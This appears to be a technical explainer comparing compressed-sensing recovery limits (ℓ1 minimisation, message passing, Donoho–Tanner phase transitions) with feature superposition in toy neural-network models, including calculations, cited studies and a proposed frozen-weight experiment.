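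Sarkar and Deka also tested whether linear classifiers could still detect six broad properties in the students' hidden states, such as whether a text is in French or contains code. Even at a width of 128, accuracy differed from the teacher's by only 1.3 percentage points on average. They conclude that the loss comes from thousands of finer features, but they did not check whether individual features disappear in the predicted order.

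In 48 toy-model configurations with 10 to 40 features, the formula ranked the floors better than it predicted their exact values. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured floors but were systematically too high. The claim that no student can do better than the formula lacks a full proof, because it relies on a recovery limit for random matrices and a student can learn a matrix that is not random.

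## Can a single ReLU readout recover as much as ℓ1 minimisation?

A single ReLU readout cannot recover as much as ℓ1 minimisation. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active, ℓ1 minimisation with nonnegative entries needs about 307 random measurements, while a single ReLU readout needs about 2,500 just to identify the active features. The recovery boundary therefore depends on the decoder as well as the matrix. For a one-step decoder, the boundary on the plane of δ and ρ falls to zero as N grows.

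### One threshold

Suppose the feature directions are random unit vectors in m dimensions, and k features are active, each with value 1. The dot product of two random directions has mean 0 and variance 1/m, so the interference on each readout is roughly normal with standard deviation √(k/m). Readouts of inactive features scatter around 0, and those of active features around 1.

A bias followed by a ReLU acts as a threshold. It identifies the active features correctly if every inactive readout falls below it and every active one above it. The largest of N normal numbers is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, and the smallest of k is about √(2 ln k) below it. The two groups therefore separate if

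$$\sqrt{\frac km}\,\bigl(\sqrt{2\ln N}+\sqrt{2\ln k}\bigr)<1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m>2k\bigl(\sqrt{\ln N}+\sqrt{\ln k}\bigr)^2$$

For N = 10,000 and k = 50, this gives a width of m ≈ 2,513. The best threshold is about 0.6 rather than 0.5, because inactive features, which must stay below it, far outnumber active ones. The formula somewhat overestimates the width needed at this size. The largest of 9,950 normal numbers is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the smallest of 50 is about 2.25 below. Those values give a width of about 1,860, which is still six times what ℓ1 minimisation needs.

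For very sparse inputs, a single ReLU readout needs only a constant factor more width than ℓ1 minimisation. If k grows like N^a for some a below 1, the ratio of the two widths tends to (1 + √a)/(1 − √a). This is 3 for a = 1/4 and about 5.8 for a = 1/2, and it approaches 1 as a goes to 0.

The comparison is much worse at a fixed point of the Donoho–Tanner plane. There k/m = ρ is constant, so the interference has standard deviation √ρ at every size. But the number of readouts keeps growing, and eventually some inactive feature crosses any threshold. For m = N/2, the formula gives these limits:

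| N | Active features, one threshold | ρ, one threshold | Active features, nonnegative ℓ1 | ρ, nonnegative ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.028 | 279 | 0.558 |
| 10,000 | 94 | 0.019 | 2,790 | 0.558 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,600 | 0.011 | 279,000 | 0.558 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3.5 million | 0.007 | 279 million | 0.558 |

The limit on ρ falls roughly as 1/(8 ln N), so slowly that someone running an experiment at a single size could mistake it for a fixed boundary.

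A ReLU readout that identifies the active features still gets their values wrong by about √(k/m), or 0.14 at m = 2,500, because each active readout contains interference. ℓ1 minimisation recovers the vector exactly once m is past the boundary.

Unequal values make recovery harder for the threshold, but not for ℓ1 minimisation. If the active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest of 50 is typically about 0.02, and the interference on every inactive feature would have to stay below that. By the same estimate, random directions would then need more than 700,000 dimensions, although 10,000 are enough to give every feature its own dimension. For this reason, Ivanitskiy and colleagues allow only the values 0 and 1 in their theorems about the ReLU readout.

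### Typical sets and all sets of active features

Their first theorem covers random inputs, in which each feature is active independently with probability p. The bias on feature i is

$$b_i=-\tfrac12\|W_i\|^2-p\sum_{j\ne i}W_i\cdot W_j$$

The first part puts the threshold halfway between inactive and active, and the second removes the average interference. Only the random fluctuation of the interference can then cause a mistake. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, limits the chance of a large fluctuation for one feature, and adding these chances over all N features brings in a logarithm. If the directions have length 1 and are spread evenly through the space, the readout identifies all the active features with probability at least 1 − ε provided that

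$$k\le m\left(\frac1{8\ln(2N/\varepsilon)}-\frac\mu6\right)$$

where k = pN is the average number of active features and μ is the size of the largest overlap. When μ is much smaller than 1/ln N, the readout can handle up to order m/log N active features, in agreement with the estimate above.

The theorem's constants are conservative. For N = 10,000 and k = 50, even when all overlaps are as small as geometry allows, it requires about 4,950 dimensions to guarantee a 50% success rate and about 6,700 to guarantee 99%. For random directions it guarantees nothing at this size, because their largest overlap is too big. A second part of the theorem bounds the error in the recovered values. The number of dimensions it requires grows as the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

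Ivanitskiy and colleagues also ask when one bias vector works for every set of up to k active features. It must keep each inactive feature off even when the k features with the most positive overlaps with it are active, and keep each active feature on even when the k − 1 features with the most negative overlaps with it are also active. Such a bias vector exists exactly when, for each feature i, the k most positive overlaps and the magnitudes of the k − 1 most negative ones add up to less than ‖W_i‖².

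Sorting the overlaps is enough to check this condition, whereas the corresponding condition for ℓ1 minimisation is hard to verify for a given matrix. In the colour example, every overlap is −1/2, so the sum is (k − 1)/2. This is below 1 for k = 2 but not for k = 3, so the readout identifies any two colours but not all three.

For an equiangular tight frame with N > m + 1, in which all overlaps have the same size, the condition gives the exact limit

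$$k=\left\lfloor\frac12\left\lceil\sqrt{\frac{m(N-1)}{N-m}}\,\right\rceil\right\rfloor$$

which is about √m/2 when N is much larger than m. For Gaussian matrices, the theorem puts the limit between order √(m/log N) and order √m. At N = 10,000 and m = 5,000, it guarantees with 90% probability that the limit is between 3 and 238, and a rough count of the largest overlaps suggests a value near 10.

The limit on k is higher for typical sets than for worst-case sets because the overlaps in a typical set partly cancel. Overlaps are about 1/√m in size, and in a random set they have mixed signs, so k of them add up to about √(k/m). An opponent who knows W can activate k features whose overlaps with one readout all have the same sign, giving a sum of about k/√m. Keeping the first sum below a constant allows k to grow almost in proportion to m, while keeping the second below a constant limits k to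 about √m. With N = 2m, the formula for equiangular tight frames gives worst-case limits of 50 features at N = 10,000 and 500 at N = 1,000,000. These values are only indicative, since such frames exist only for certain sizes. The limits for typical sets with random directions were 94 and 5,600, so the gap widens as N grows.

Could a better matrix avoid the worst case? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that it mostly cannot. They allow any feature directions and a separate, freely chosen readout direction for each feature, whereas the toy model uses the same direction for both. For a linear readout to recover every vector with k nonzero entries to within a fixed error, the width must be at least of order

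$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac Nk$$

and a width of order k² log N is enough. ℓ1 minimisation needs a width only linear in k, up to the logarithm. The lower bound also holds for binary features read by linear classifiers, so adding a bias and an activation function does not remove the nearly quadratic growth.

The proof uses the fact that the matrix of each readout's response to each feature has rank at most m. If m is small, a theorem of Noga Alon implies that any large group of features contains a pair in which one strongly disturbs the readout of the other. Turán's theorem on graphs then shows that there are many such pairs, so at least 2k features strongly disturb the same readout. At least k of them push it in the same direction, and activating those together produces too large an error.

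For the ReLU readout, the limit of about √m on worst-case sets is a limit of the readout itself. Guarantees for ℓ1 minimisation that rely only on the size of the overlaps also stop at √m, but Shi and colleagues note that this limit comes from the method of proof. Guarantees that use stronger properties of the matrix cover many more nonzero entries.

### Repeating the threshold

Approximate message passing closes the gap to ℓ1 minimisation by using the threshold many times. For nonnegative vectors and measurement columns of length 1, it starts from x⁰ = 0 and z⁰ = y and repeats

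$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x^t+A^{\top}z^t-\theta_t\bigr)$$
$$z^{t}=y-Ax^{t}+\frac{\text{number of nonzero entries in }x^{t}}{m}\;z^{t-1}$$

The algorithm normally runs for many rounds. Its first round computes ReLU(Aᵀy − θ₀), which is the toy model's readout with equal biases.

After the first round, the algorithm takes the measurements y and subtracts Ax¹, the measurements its estimate x¹ would produce. The remainder, y − Ax¹, comes only from the errors in the estimate. The algorithm correlates this remainder with the columns of A and adds the result to x¹ to get a new reading of every entry. Smaller errors cause less interference, so the algorithm can use a lower threshold, and the next estimate is better still.

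For N = 10,000, k = 50 and m = 500, the interference in the first round has a standard deviation of 0.32. A threshold of 0.6 would let through about 290 inactive features and miss about 5 active ones, so one round fails badly. With a well-chosen threshold in each round, the theory predicts that the interference variance shrinks by a factor of at least 500/307, or about 1.6, per round:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
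|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the interference, at most | 0.316 | 0.152 | 0.093 | 0.028 | 0.002 |

After three rounds, the interference is already low enough for a single threshold to separate the two groups. When m is below 307, the errors stop shrinking regardless of the thresholds.

The last term in the formula for z is the correction term, which physicists call the Onsager reaction term. The algorithm uses the same matrix A in every round, so its errors depend on A. Part of each entry's estimate passes through A and Aᵀ and returns to the same entry, where it would be counted as new evidence. The correction term cancels the returning part. *The phase diagram of compressed sensing with ℓ0-norm regularization* (Barbier, Lucibello and colleagues, 2024) explains that this makes z behave like a random Gaussian vector when N is large. The round-by-round prediction of the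 error depends on this Gaussian behaviour.

In their 2009 paper on message passing, Donoho and colleagues tested the prediction with N = 5,000, m = 1,500 and 4.5% of the entries equal to 1. The measured curves for mean squared error, the share of missed entries and the share of false alarms were hard to tell apart from the predicted ones. In further runs at N = 1,000, the algorithm's 50% success line matched the ℓ1 curve with the correction term and was substantially lower without it.

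The loss depends on the thresholds and the number of iterations. With a suitable step size and a small fixed threshold, iterative thresholding without the correction also approaches the ℓ1 solution, but usually much more slowly. The single readout's main limitation is that it performs only one round, and a network would need something like an extra layer for each further round.

### Algorithms that go past the ℓ1 curve

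Approximate message passing can use denoisers other than soft thresholding. The 2013 paper by Donoho and colleagues gives a general rule for Gaussian matrices. The smallest workable m/N equals the average squared error of the optimally tuned denoiser on the hardest signals of the given sparsity, with noise of variance 1. A better denoiser therefore moves the boundary without any change to the matrix. The rule also covers structured vectors, such as those whose nonzero entries come in blocks.

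An even better denoiser is possible if the decoder knows how the nonzero values are distributed. Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing*, replace soft thresholding by the average value of an entry given its noisy reading, which they calculate with Bayes' rule. For signed vectors in which 40% of the entries are nonzero, with Gaussian values, the limits are:

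| Decoder | Smallest m/N | Measurements for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 minimisation | about 0.75 | 750 |
| Bayesian message passing | about 0.59 | 590 |
| Unlimited computation | 0.40 | 400 |

The last row is the density itself. If m is larger than k, a wrong set of k columns can reproduce the measurements only by coincidence, so an exhaustive search finds the right answer.

When m/N is between 0.40 and 0.59, the true vector is still the most probable one, but the algorithm gets stuck at a second, locally stable solution with a large error. Krzakala and colleagues compare this to a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a crystal forms. They design matrices that give extra measurements to a small block of the vector's entries, so that this block acts as the crystal. The algorithm recovers it first, and other measurements link it to neighbouring blocks, which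 then become easier to recover. In one test with N = 40,000 and the same density, this worked at m/N = 0.5, where an ordinary random matrix fails. With more blocks, the required m/N approaches the density, but the algorithm needs more rounds.

These matrices do not improve ℓ1 minimisation. Its errors grow continuously from zero as m falls below the boundary, so there is no trap that a seed could help it escape.

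Universality holds for a given decoder, but different decoders can have different boundaries. At N = 15,000, Bayesian message passing gave nearly the same errors with Gaussian matrices as with matrices whose entries took two opposite values, as the theory predicts. Its boundary is far from the ℓ1 curve, but its advantage over ℓ1 minimisation depends on the signal. When the nonzero entries were all 1 or −1 but the algorithm assumed Gaussian values, ℓ1 minimisation did slightly better in a narrow range. A small amount of noise also removes the sharp jump, which disappeared for Gaussian values of variance 1 once the noise variance exceeded about 0.0008.

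Penalising the number of nonzero entries instead of their sizes can also improve on ℓ1 minimisation. Message passing can do this with a hard threshold, which leaves large readings unchanged, but Barbier and colleagues show that this algorithm diverges unless it starts close to the answer. Two versions that are more elaborate succeed from an uninformed start and need fewer Gaussian measurements than ℓ1 minimisation.

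### Do lower bounds put a ceiling on superposition?

Elhage and colleagues used the k log(N/k) lower bound from compressed sensing to limit how many features can share a layer, because the toy model's decoder is weaker than the decoders used in compressed sensing. This reasoning holds if both decoders must meet the same standard of accuracy. But the toy model does not have to recover anything exactly, and the bound depends on what counts as recovery.

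With exact arithmetic, there is almost no ceiling. A decoder with unlimited computation can recover a typical vector with 50 nonzero entries from 51 random measurements, whatever N is. If every active feature has the value 1, even one measurement with random weights is enough, because different sets of features almost surely give different sums. But the decoder would have to distinguish about 10¹³⁵ possible sums. Shi and colleagues make the general point that without a limit on precision, a fixed number of dimensions places no limit on the number of distinct messages. The k log(N/k) bound holds only if recovery must tolerate small errors in the measurements. This is a reasonable assumption for a trained network, since a ReLU readout with moderate weights can't separate nearly identical hidden states.

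Allowing errors in the output also weakens the ceiling. Naming the exact set of 50 active features among 10,000 takes about 450 bits, while naming any 25 of them correctly takes about 200. If each hidden dimension carries a fixed number of usable bits, a decoder that may miss half the active features needs less than half the width. A network trained on squared error makes this kind of compromise, because missing a feature or reading it inaccurately adds only a little to the loss. The estimated critical width of 265 for this example therefore doesn't contradict the higher width of 307 that exact ℓ1 recovery needs.

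With these changes, the number of bits is still roughly proportional to k log(N/k), though with a smaller constant, at least when the permitted share of errors stays fixed. At a fixed density and accuracy, the number of features can therefore still grow at most in proportion to the width. We can't use this argument to calculate how many features a layer of a given width holds unless we know the permitted error and the precision of the hidden values.

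Garg and colleagues conclude that a layer can store exponentially many features even with a linear readout. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two hold different quantities fixed. If k is fixed, a width of k² log N is enough, so N can grow exponentially with the width m. If p is fixed, the average number of active features, k = pN, grows with N. Exponential capacity therefore requires features to become rarer as N increases.

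## Do learned feature directions act like a random matrix?

Whether learned feature directions act like a random matrix seems to depend on how many features share each dimension. With about two per dimension, toy models often arrange their feature directions in opposite pairs or other small shapes, which are much worse for exact recovery than random directions. With dozens per dimension, the learned directions look close to random in the published statistics. But we can't tell from those statistics where ℓ1 minimisation would start to fail, and there appears to be no published measurement of that point.

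### One polytope, two questions

The N feature directions can be treated as points in m dimensions, and their convex hull is a polytope. Elhage and colleagues point out that every way of superposing features corresponds to such a polytope, because its shape determines all the inner products in WᵀW. Recovery theory studies the share of groups of k corners of this same hull that form faces. When the origin lies inside the hull, those are the groups that nonnegative ℓ1 minimisation recovers. Training a toy model amounts to searching for the hull with the lowest average error.

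The small shapes that toy models learn lie in perpendicular subspaces, and their combined convex hull is their tegum product. For example, a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it form a triangular bipyramid, which is two pyramids joined at their base. A group of corners forms a face of the product if its members within each shape form a face of that shape. The bipyramid has five corners. Of the 10 possible pairs, 9 form edges, all except the pair of opposite tips, and 6 of the 10 possible triples form faces.

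This rule gives the recovery limit for a large model built entirely from copies of one shape. The table shows the number of active features at which nonnegative recovery succeeds half the time, for about 1,000 features:

| Shape | N | m | Recovery fails if any copy has | k at 50% success | Growth with N | k for a Gaussian matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 1,000 | 750 | all four features active | 230 | N^(3/4) | 574 |
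| Triangle | 999 | 666 | all three features active | 128 | N^(2/3) | 462 |
| Opposite pair | 1,000 | 500 | both features active | 37 | N^(1/2) | 279 |
| Pentagon | 1,000 | 400 | two non-neighbouring features active | 27 | N^(1/2) | 192 |

The Gaussian limits grow in proportion to N, so every one of these shapes falls further behind as the model grows.

### The calculation for opposite pairs

With 500 perpendicular pairs, the hull is a cross-polytope in 500 dimensions. Any group of corners forms a face unless it contains two opposite corners. To find the success rate, choose the k active features one at a time. After i choices without a complete pair, N − i features remain, and i of them would complete a pair. So

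$$\text{success rate}=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-2i}{N-i}\approx e^{-k^2/(2N)}$$

At N = 1,000, this probability is 82% for 20 active features, 50% for 37 and 0.4% for 100. At 279 active features, where a Gaussian matrix still succeeds half the time, it is about 10⁻²⁴. The probability falls to 50% at about 1.18√N active features, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

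### Why training chooses pairs anyway

Training minimises the average squared error, and one complete pair adds little to it. Suppose the 1,000 features are active independently, each with probability 0.037, and take values between 0 and 1. About half of all inputs then have at least one complete pair, but the expected squared error, summed over all features, is only 0.23 per input. For comparison, the squared feature values add up to 12.3 on average. Giving 500 features their own dimensions and dropping the rest would result in an expected squared error of 6.0.

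Random directions would also do worse than pairs here. A rough calculation that treats the interference as Gaussian gives an error of about 2.7 for random directions, even with the best common bias and scale. With a ReLU readout, all the active features can interfere with every readout when directions are random, whereas only one other feature can in a pair. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is why toy models favour perpendicular groups.

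The ranking reverses, with random directions better than opposite pairs, if the decoder is ℓ1 minimisation, as in the Donoho–Tanner theory. ℓ1 minimisation would recover nearly every such input exactly from random directions. With opposite pairs, it does no better than the toy model's ReLU readout, because the two give the same output on every nonnegative input when the readout has unit directions and no biases.

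### Directions in large models

Pairs hold two features per dimension, and none of the shapes Elhage and colleagues list holds more than 8/3. In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, a model of width 350 represents all 10,000 features, or about 29 per dimension, so its directions can't be a collection of those small shapes.

To study these directions, Guo and colleagues trained the variant in which all directions have the same length. In the full-representation phase, its loss, bias and common length are very close to those of the original model. With 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, the average overlap between two directions was −1/(N − 1), the lowest possible value, and the variance of the overlaps reached the Welch bound. The directions therefore nearly form a tight frame, which means they cover all m dimensions evenly.

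Random directions already come close to the bound when N is much larger than m. Their mean squared overlap is about 11% above the bound at m = 1,000 and twice the bound at m = 5,000. Learned directions may resemble random ones partly because training starts from random directions.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues list similar findings from other work. The learned W sometimes resembles an equiangular tight frame, in which all overlaps have the same size. When features differ in frequency, the directions of the more common ones have overlaps of approximately equal size, and there is some evidence of this in GPT-2's weights. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove that the overlaps in a real equiangular tight frame with N > m + 1 have fairly balanced signs. For N = 2m, at least about a quarter of each direction's overlaps are positive and at least about a quarter are negative, except possibly for one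 direction.

These signs are encouraging, since several such frames matched the Gaussian boundary in experiments. But a random-looking frame and a set of opposite pairs can have the same average and variance of overlaps. In the example with 500 pairs, each direction has one overlap of −1 and 998 of zero. The average is −1/999 and the mean square is 1/999, so the pairs meet both bounds exactly.

The shape of the interference distribution is more informative. Guo and colleagues reconstructed it from the learned overlaps and found that it was close to Gaussian at small m. As m/N increased, it became skewed, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian with the same variance. This skew lowers the loss because the ReLU removes negative interference. Opposite pairs are an extreme case of this skew. The learned directions seem to become less random as m/N increases, although this experiment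 doesn't show whether they end up as opposite pairs.

### What full capacity implies

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important features, at widths from 16 to 512 and densities from 0.01 to 1. In nearly all of them, the feature dimensionalities D_i added up to about m, the maximum.

They prove that if the sum is exactly m, every feature direction is an eigenvector of the matrix F = WWᵀ. The upper limit on D_i, the leverage score of feature i, comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

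$$\|W_i\|^4\le\bigl(W_i^{\top}FW_i\bigr)\bigl(W_i^{\top}F^{-1}W_i\bigr)$$

The leverage scores add up to m, so a total of m requires equality for every feature, which holds only if every feature is an eigenvector. Features with different eigenvalues are then perpendicular, and those with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame for the subspace they span.

The theorem groups features only by eigenvalue, so it doesn't imply that large models also consist of small perpendicular shapes. All 1,000 directions in the example with 500 pairs have the eigenvalue 2, and so do those of an equiangular tight frame with N = 2m. In both cases the theorem puts all N features in one group. Ivanov and colleagues note that a tight frame doesn't have a unique geometry unless it has exactly one more feature than dimensions.

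Capacity also doesn't depend on the signs of the feature directions. Reversing one direction in an opposite pair makes the two features indistinguishable but leaves F and every D_i unchanged.

When m is small, random unit directions reach nearly full capacity without any training. Their dimensionalities add up to about m/(1 + m/N), which for 1,024 features is 98% of the maximum at m = 16 and 67% at m = 512. Finding nearly full capacity after training is therefore informative mainly for the wider models. Ivanov and colleagues also found slight departures from full capacity on very sparse data, where a few features spread over many eigenvalues.

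*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same features from different random starting points. The two autoencoders in each pair learned feature directions with different inner products, so the data alone didn't determine the geometry. We would expect this if the directions were random-looking, but also if they formed opposite pairs and the features were paired by chance.

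### Checking the conditions for universality

An earlier section derived a list of checks from the universality theorems and their known exceptions. They use P, the projection onto the row space of W. For large toy models, the evidence is as follows:

| Condition | Evidence from trained models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| W has rank m | The directions cover all dimensions nearly evenly | Satisfied in the models measured |
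| Every feature has about the same weight in P | Equal lengths and a nearly tight frame put the diagonal of P near m/N | Satisfied with full representation; dropped features violate it |
| No two directions are strongly related | The statistics above don't include the largest overlaps | Unverified |
| Active positions are unrelated to W | True by design if features are independent and equally frequent | Depends on the data |
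| Column signs have no special pattern | Interference is skewed when m/N is large | Plausible at small m/N, doubtful near 1/2 |

The third condition matters most, since a single opposite partner for each feature is enough to ruin recovery.

Correlated features break the fourth condition. When Elhage and colleagues trained models on correlated features, the models placed features that are never active together in opposite directions, and features that are always active together in perpendicular directions where possible. Such adaptation can take recovery far beyond the Gaussian limit. If the two features in each of the 500 opposite pairs are never active together, ℓ1 minimisation recovers vectors with as many as 500 active features from 500 measurements, compared with 279 for a Gaussian matrix.

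### The nearest experiments

One could settle the question for a given model by freezing its trained W and running ℓ1 minimisation on new sparse vectors. No published experiment appears to have done this for toy models of several sizes and compared the results with the Donoho–Tanner curve.

Wu, Dimakis and colleagues came close to testing this in *Learning a Compressed Sensing Measurement Matrix via Gradient Unrolling* (2018). To learn a measurement matrix A that works well with ℓ1 minimisation on a particular kind of data, they trained a network that compresses x to Ax and decodes it with a fixed number of steps that imitate an ℓ1 solver. After training, they froze A, replaced the learned decoder with a real ℓ1 solver that enforces nonnegative entries, and counted how many test vectors it recovered exactly.

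Across six datasets, the learned matrices needed 1.1 to 3 times fewer measurements than Gaussian ones. But in all six, the positions of the nonzero entries had some structure, such as blocks or related words, so the comparison doesn't show what happens with independent features. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2018 finding by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues that standard word embeddings, used as measurement matrices for text with ℓ1 minimisation as the decoder, also needed fewer measurements than random matrices.

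Two of their comparisons are more relevant to toy models. In one, the baseline was a simple autoencoder, ReLU(BᵀAx), which differs from the toy model in having separate matrices for compression and readout and no biases. In the other, on records of employees' access requests, they removed all the solver-like steps from their own network. By their equations, this leaves ReLU(AᵀAx), the toy model without biases. With ℓ1 minimisation as the final decoder, the matrices from both simpler networks performed worse than those from the full method.

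The decoder used in training affects the matrix. On one synthetic dataset with 20 measurements, ℓ1 recovery had an error of 0.097 when training used 10 solver-like steps, and below 10⁻¹⁵ when it used 30. A toy model trains through a single step, so its matrix may suit ℓ1 minimisation less well than its average statistics suggest.

### A test with frozen weights

A direct test could use N independent, equally important features, with N = 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 and widths of N/10, N/4 and N/2. Models trained at a density of 0.01 should represent every feature at all these widths, and the lengths of the directions would confirm it. Ten training runs per size would show how much the result varies between matrices.

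After training, W is fixed and replaces the random matrix in the usual recovery experiment with nonnegative vectors, which finds the k at which half the trials succeed. With 200 vectors for each of the ten matrices, the sampling error in this k would be about a third of an active feature at N = 1,000 and m = 500. This assumes that the transition is about as wide as in Donoho and Tanner's experiments and that the ten matrices behave alike.

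Four controls would help to explain any difference:

- Random unit directions of the same shape give the reference boundary at finite size.
- Hand-built opposite pairs should fail at the calculated limits, which checks the procedure.
- Trained matrices with their columns rescaled to equal length show whether unequal lengths matter.
- Trained matrices with randomly reversed columns show whether the signs matter.

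Starting some training runs with feature directions in opposite pairs would also help show whether random-looking directions are just left over from a random start.

Experiments need to compare different values of N. At m = N/2, quadrupling N from 1,000 to 4,000 should raise the 50% point from 279 to about 1,116 if the directions act like a Gaussian matrix, but only from 37 to about 74 if they form pairs.

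| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The learned and random boundaries agree, or the gap in ρ shrinks as N grows | The learned matrix shares the Gaussian boundary, and the toy model's weaker recovery comes from its decoder |
| The learned boundary is lower and ρ falls towards zero | Small groups of closely related directions cause failures, as in opposite pairs |
| The learned boundary is lower until the columns are rescaled | Unequal lengths explain the gap |
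| The learned boundary is higher until random columns are reversed | Training has found a pattern of signs that helps nonnegative recovery |

Learned feature directions will probably match a random matrix closely at m = N/10 but fall far short of it at m = N/2, where opposite pairs can hold every feature.

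## Do the two boundaries coincide on the same axes?

The two boundaries come close at some densities but do not coincide. With 10,000 features and 50 active ones, ℓ1 minimisation with nonnegative entries needs about 307 random measurements, while the toy model's predicted critical width is 265 to 277. The two widths move apart on sparser data and cross on denser data. Their calculations share a step, which helps explain why the widths are so close.

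### Which diagrams can share axes?

The phase diagrams in Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper can't be overlaid on the recovery diagram. Their axes are density and relative importance, with N and m fixed at 2 and 1, or at 3 and 2, so each diagram has a single undersampling ratio δ. Importance also has no counterpart in ℓ1 minimisation.

With two features in one dimension, δ is 1/2 and ρ is about 2p. By the hand calculation, two equally important features switch from a dedicated to a shared dimension at p = 0.57, or ρ = 1.14. If one feature is a tenth as important as the other, they switch at p = 0.16, or ρ = 0.32. The nonnegative recovery curve has only one value at this δ, 0.558. When ρ is above 1, there are more active features than dimensions on average, and no general recovery method works.

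The 2026 diagram by Guo and colleagues is easier to compare. It plots width m against the number of active features k at N = 10,000, and these convert directly to δ = m/N and ρ = k/m. Widening a network at fixed k raises δ and lowers ρ, so each series of networks crosses the Donoho–Tanner curve exactly once.

### The overlay at 10,000 features

No source publishes this overlay, so the widths below are calculated from the formulas in earlier sections. The equal-loss width is the width at which the toy model has the same loss whether it represents every feature or drops every feature. The limiting formula for the critical width, k ln(N/k), gives twice the equal-loss width. The sharper estimate uses the same Gaussian approximation but finds the best threshold numerically.

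| k | ℓ1, nonnegative | ℓ1, signed | Toy model, equal cost | Critical width, limiting formula | Critical width, sharper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84 | 95 | 35 | 69 | 68 |
| 50 | 307 | 354 | 132 | 265 | 277 |
| 100 | 522 | 612 | 230 | 461 | 505 |
| 200 | 874 | 1,042 | 391 | 782 | 914 |

In every row, the width at which representing all the features gives the same loss as representing none is less than half the nonnegative recovery limit. That width isn't the toy model's boundary, though, because representing half the features there gives a lower loss than either. At k = 50 and m = 132, the loss is 25% lower.

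For k = 50, the measured critical width is at or somewhat below 350. That is compatible with 265, 277 and 307, and the signed limit of 354 is only just outside the range, so the measurement doesn't show which formula is right.

The change with density is more informative. The nonnegative recovery limit is 24% above the sharper estimate at k = 10, 11% above it at k = 50, 3% above it at k = 100 and 4% below it at k = 200. As the density falls further, the ratio of the two widths reaches about 1.6 when one feature in a million is active, and it tends to 2 as the density goes to zero. The close agreement around k = 100 therefore seems to be a coincidence. Differences of a few per cent mean little in any case, because the toy-model formulas assume weak interference, and at these widths the standard deviation of the interference is about half the average active value.

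### Why the shared logarithm is weak evidence

Both boundaries grow roughly as k log(N/k), but so do many others. The variance of the interference on each readout is proportional to k/m. A threshold must be about √(2 ln(N/k)) standard deviations high to keep out most of the inactive features, and typical active features exceed it only if m is at least some constant times k ln(N/k). Any method that uses a threshold to separate a few active features from Gaussian interference leads to this expression.

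Bounds on how much information a layer must hold also have this form, whatever the decoder.

When Guo and colleagues divided the widths by k ln(N/k), their critical points lined up. The nonnegative recovery limit divided by the same quantity is also nearly constant, falling only from 1.22 at k = 10 to 1.13 at k = 100. That change would be hard to see on a phase diagram. To tell the two curves apart, an experiment would have to locate the critical width to within a few per cent at several densities.

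### Just below the recovery boundary

The recovery theorems describe the probability of recovering the whole vector, which jumps from 0 to 1 in the limit. The average error changes more gradually. Ramezanali, Mitra and Sengupta (2015), in *Critical behavior and universality classes for an algorithmic phase transition*, calculated this error with the cavity method, a statistical physics technique that studies how a large system responds when one variable is removed. With enough measurements, the mean squared error of ℓ1 minimisation is zero. Below the boundary, it grows as the square of the shortfall in m/N. Their equations give this square law if the nonzero values can be arbitrarily small, as they can in the toy model.

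*Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) also finds a continuous rise. The rise is shallower when more of the nonzero values are close to zero, but the boundary stays in the same place.

For ℓ1 minimisation, the boundary for recovering the whole vector is also where the average error per entry first becomes nonzero. This weakens one of the original objections to the comparison, that compressed sensing concerns the whole vector while the toy model concerns single features.

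In the limiting theory, the toy model's loss changes in a similar way. Its value and slope are continuous at the critical width, and only its curvature jumps. But the loss is far from zero there. At k = 50 and m = 310, ℓ1 minimisation is just inside its region of exact recovery, while the toy model's limiting formula still gives a loss 43% as large as that from dropping every feature.

Physicists compare continuous transitions by their critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities change near the boundary. Ramezanali and colleagues consider a version of ℓ1 minimisation that allows a small mismatch with the measurements, controlled by a parameter λ. Exactly on the boundary, the mean squared error grows as λ^(4/3), or as λ if the penalty also includes the squares of the entries. These two closely related methods therefore belong to different universality classes in the physicists'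 sense. Nobody appears to have measured exponents for toy models, and similar exponents would not imply that the boundaries are in the same place.

### Active values, firing rates and the loss

Unlike the ℓ1 boundary, the toy model's critical width depends on the sizes of the nonzero entries. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with 16 active features, the critical width fell as the active values became more spread out, while the nonnegative recovery limit for k = 16 is about 124 regardless of the spread.

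The limiting formula gets this trend wrong. It gives a critical width of zero for equal values and 103 for the widest spread, so the constants in the overlay may also be unreliable.

Unequal firing rates also affect only the toy model's boundary. The columns of a Gaussian matrix are interchangeable, so the success of ℓ1 minimisation depends on how many entries are active, not on which ones. In the toy model, unequal rates increase the critical width, and strongly unequal rates make the transition disappear.

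The toy model can also adapt to features that are active together. Guo and colleagues point out that if all features are always active together, one direction is enough to represent them. If their active values are also all equal, a network of width 1 can reproduce every input. To recover the same inputs, ℓ1 minimisation with a random matrix would need as many measurements as each input has entries.

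The training loss can determine whether a network drops any features. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a related network in which 50 hidden neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input was active with probability 0.02. When they trained the network on squared errors, it learned half the outputs perfectly and did not learn the other half. When they used the fourth power of the errors, it learned all 100 about equally well.

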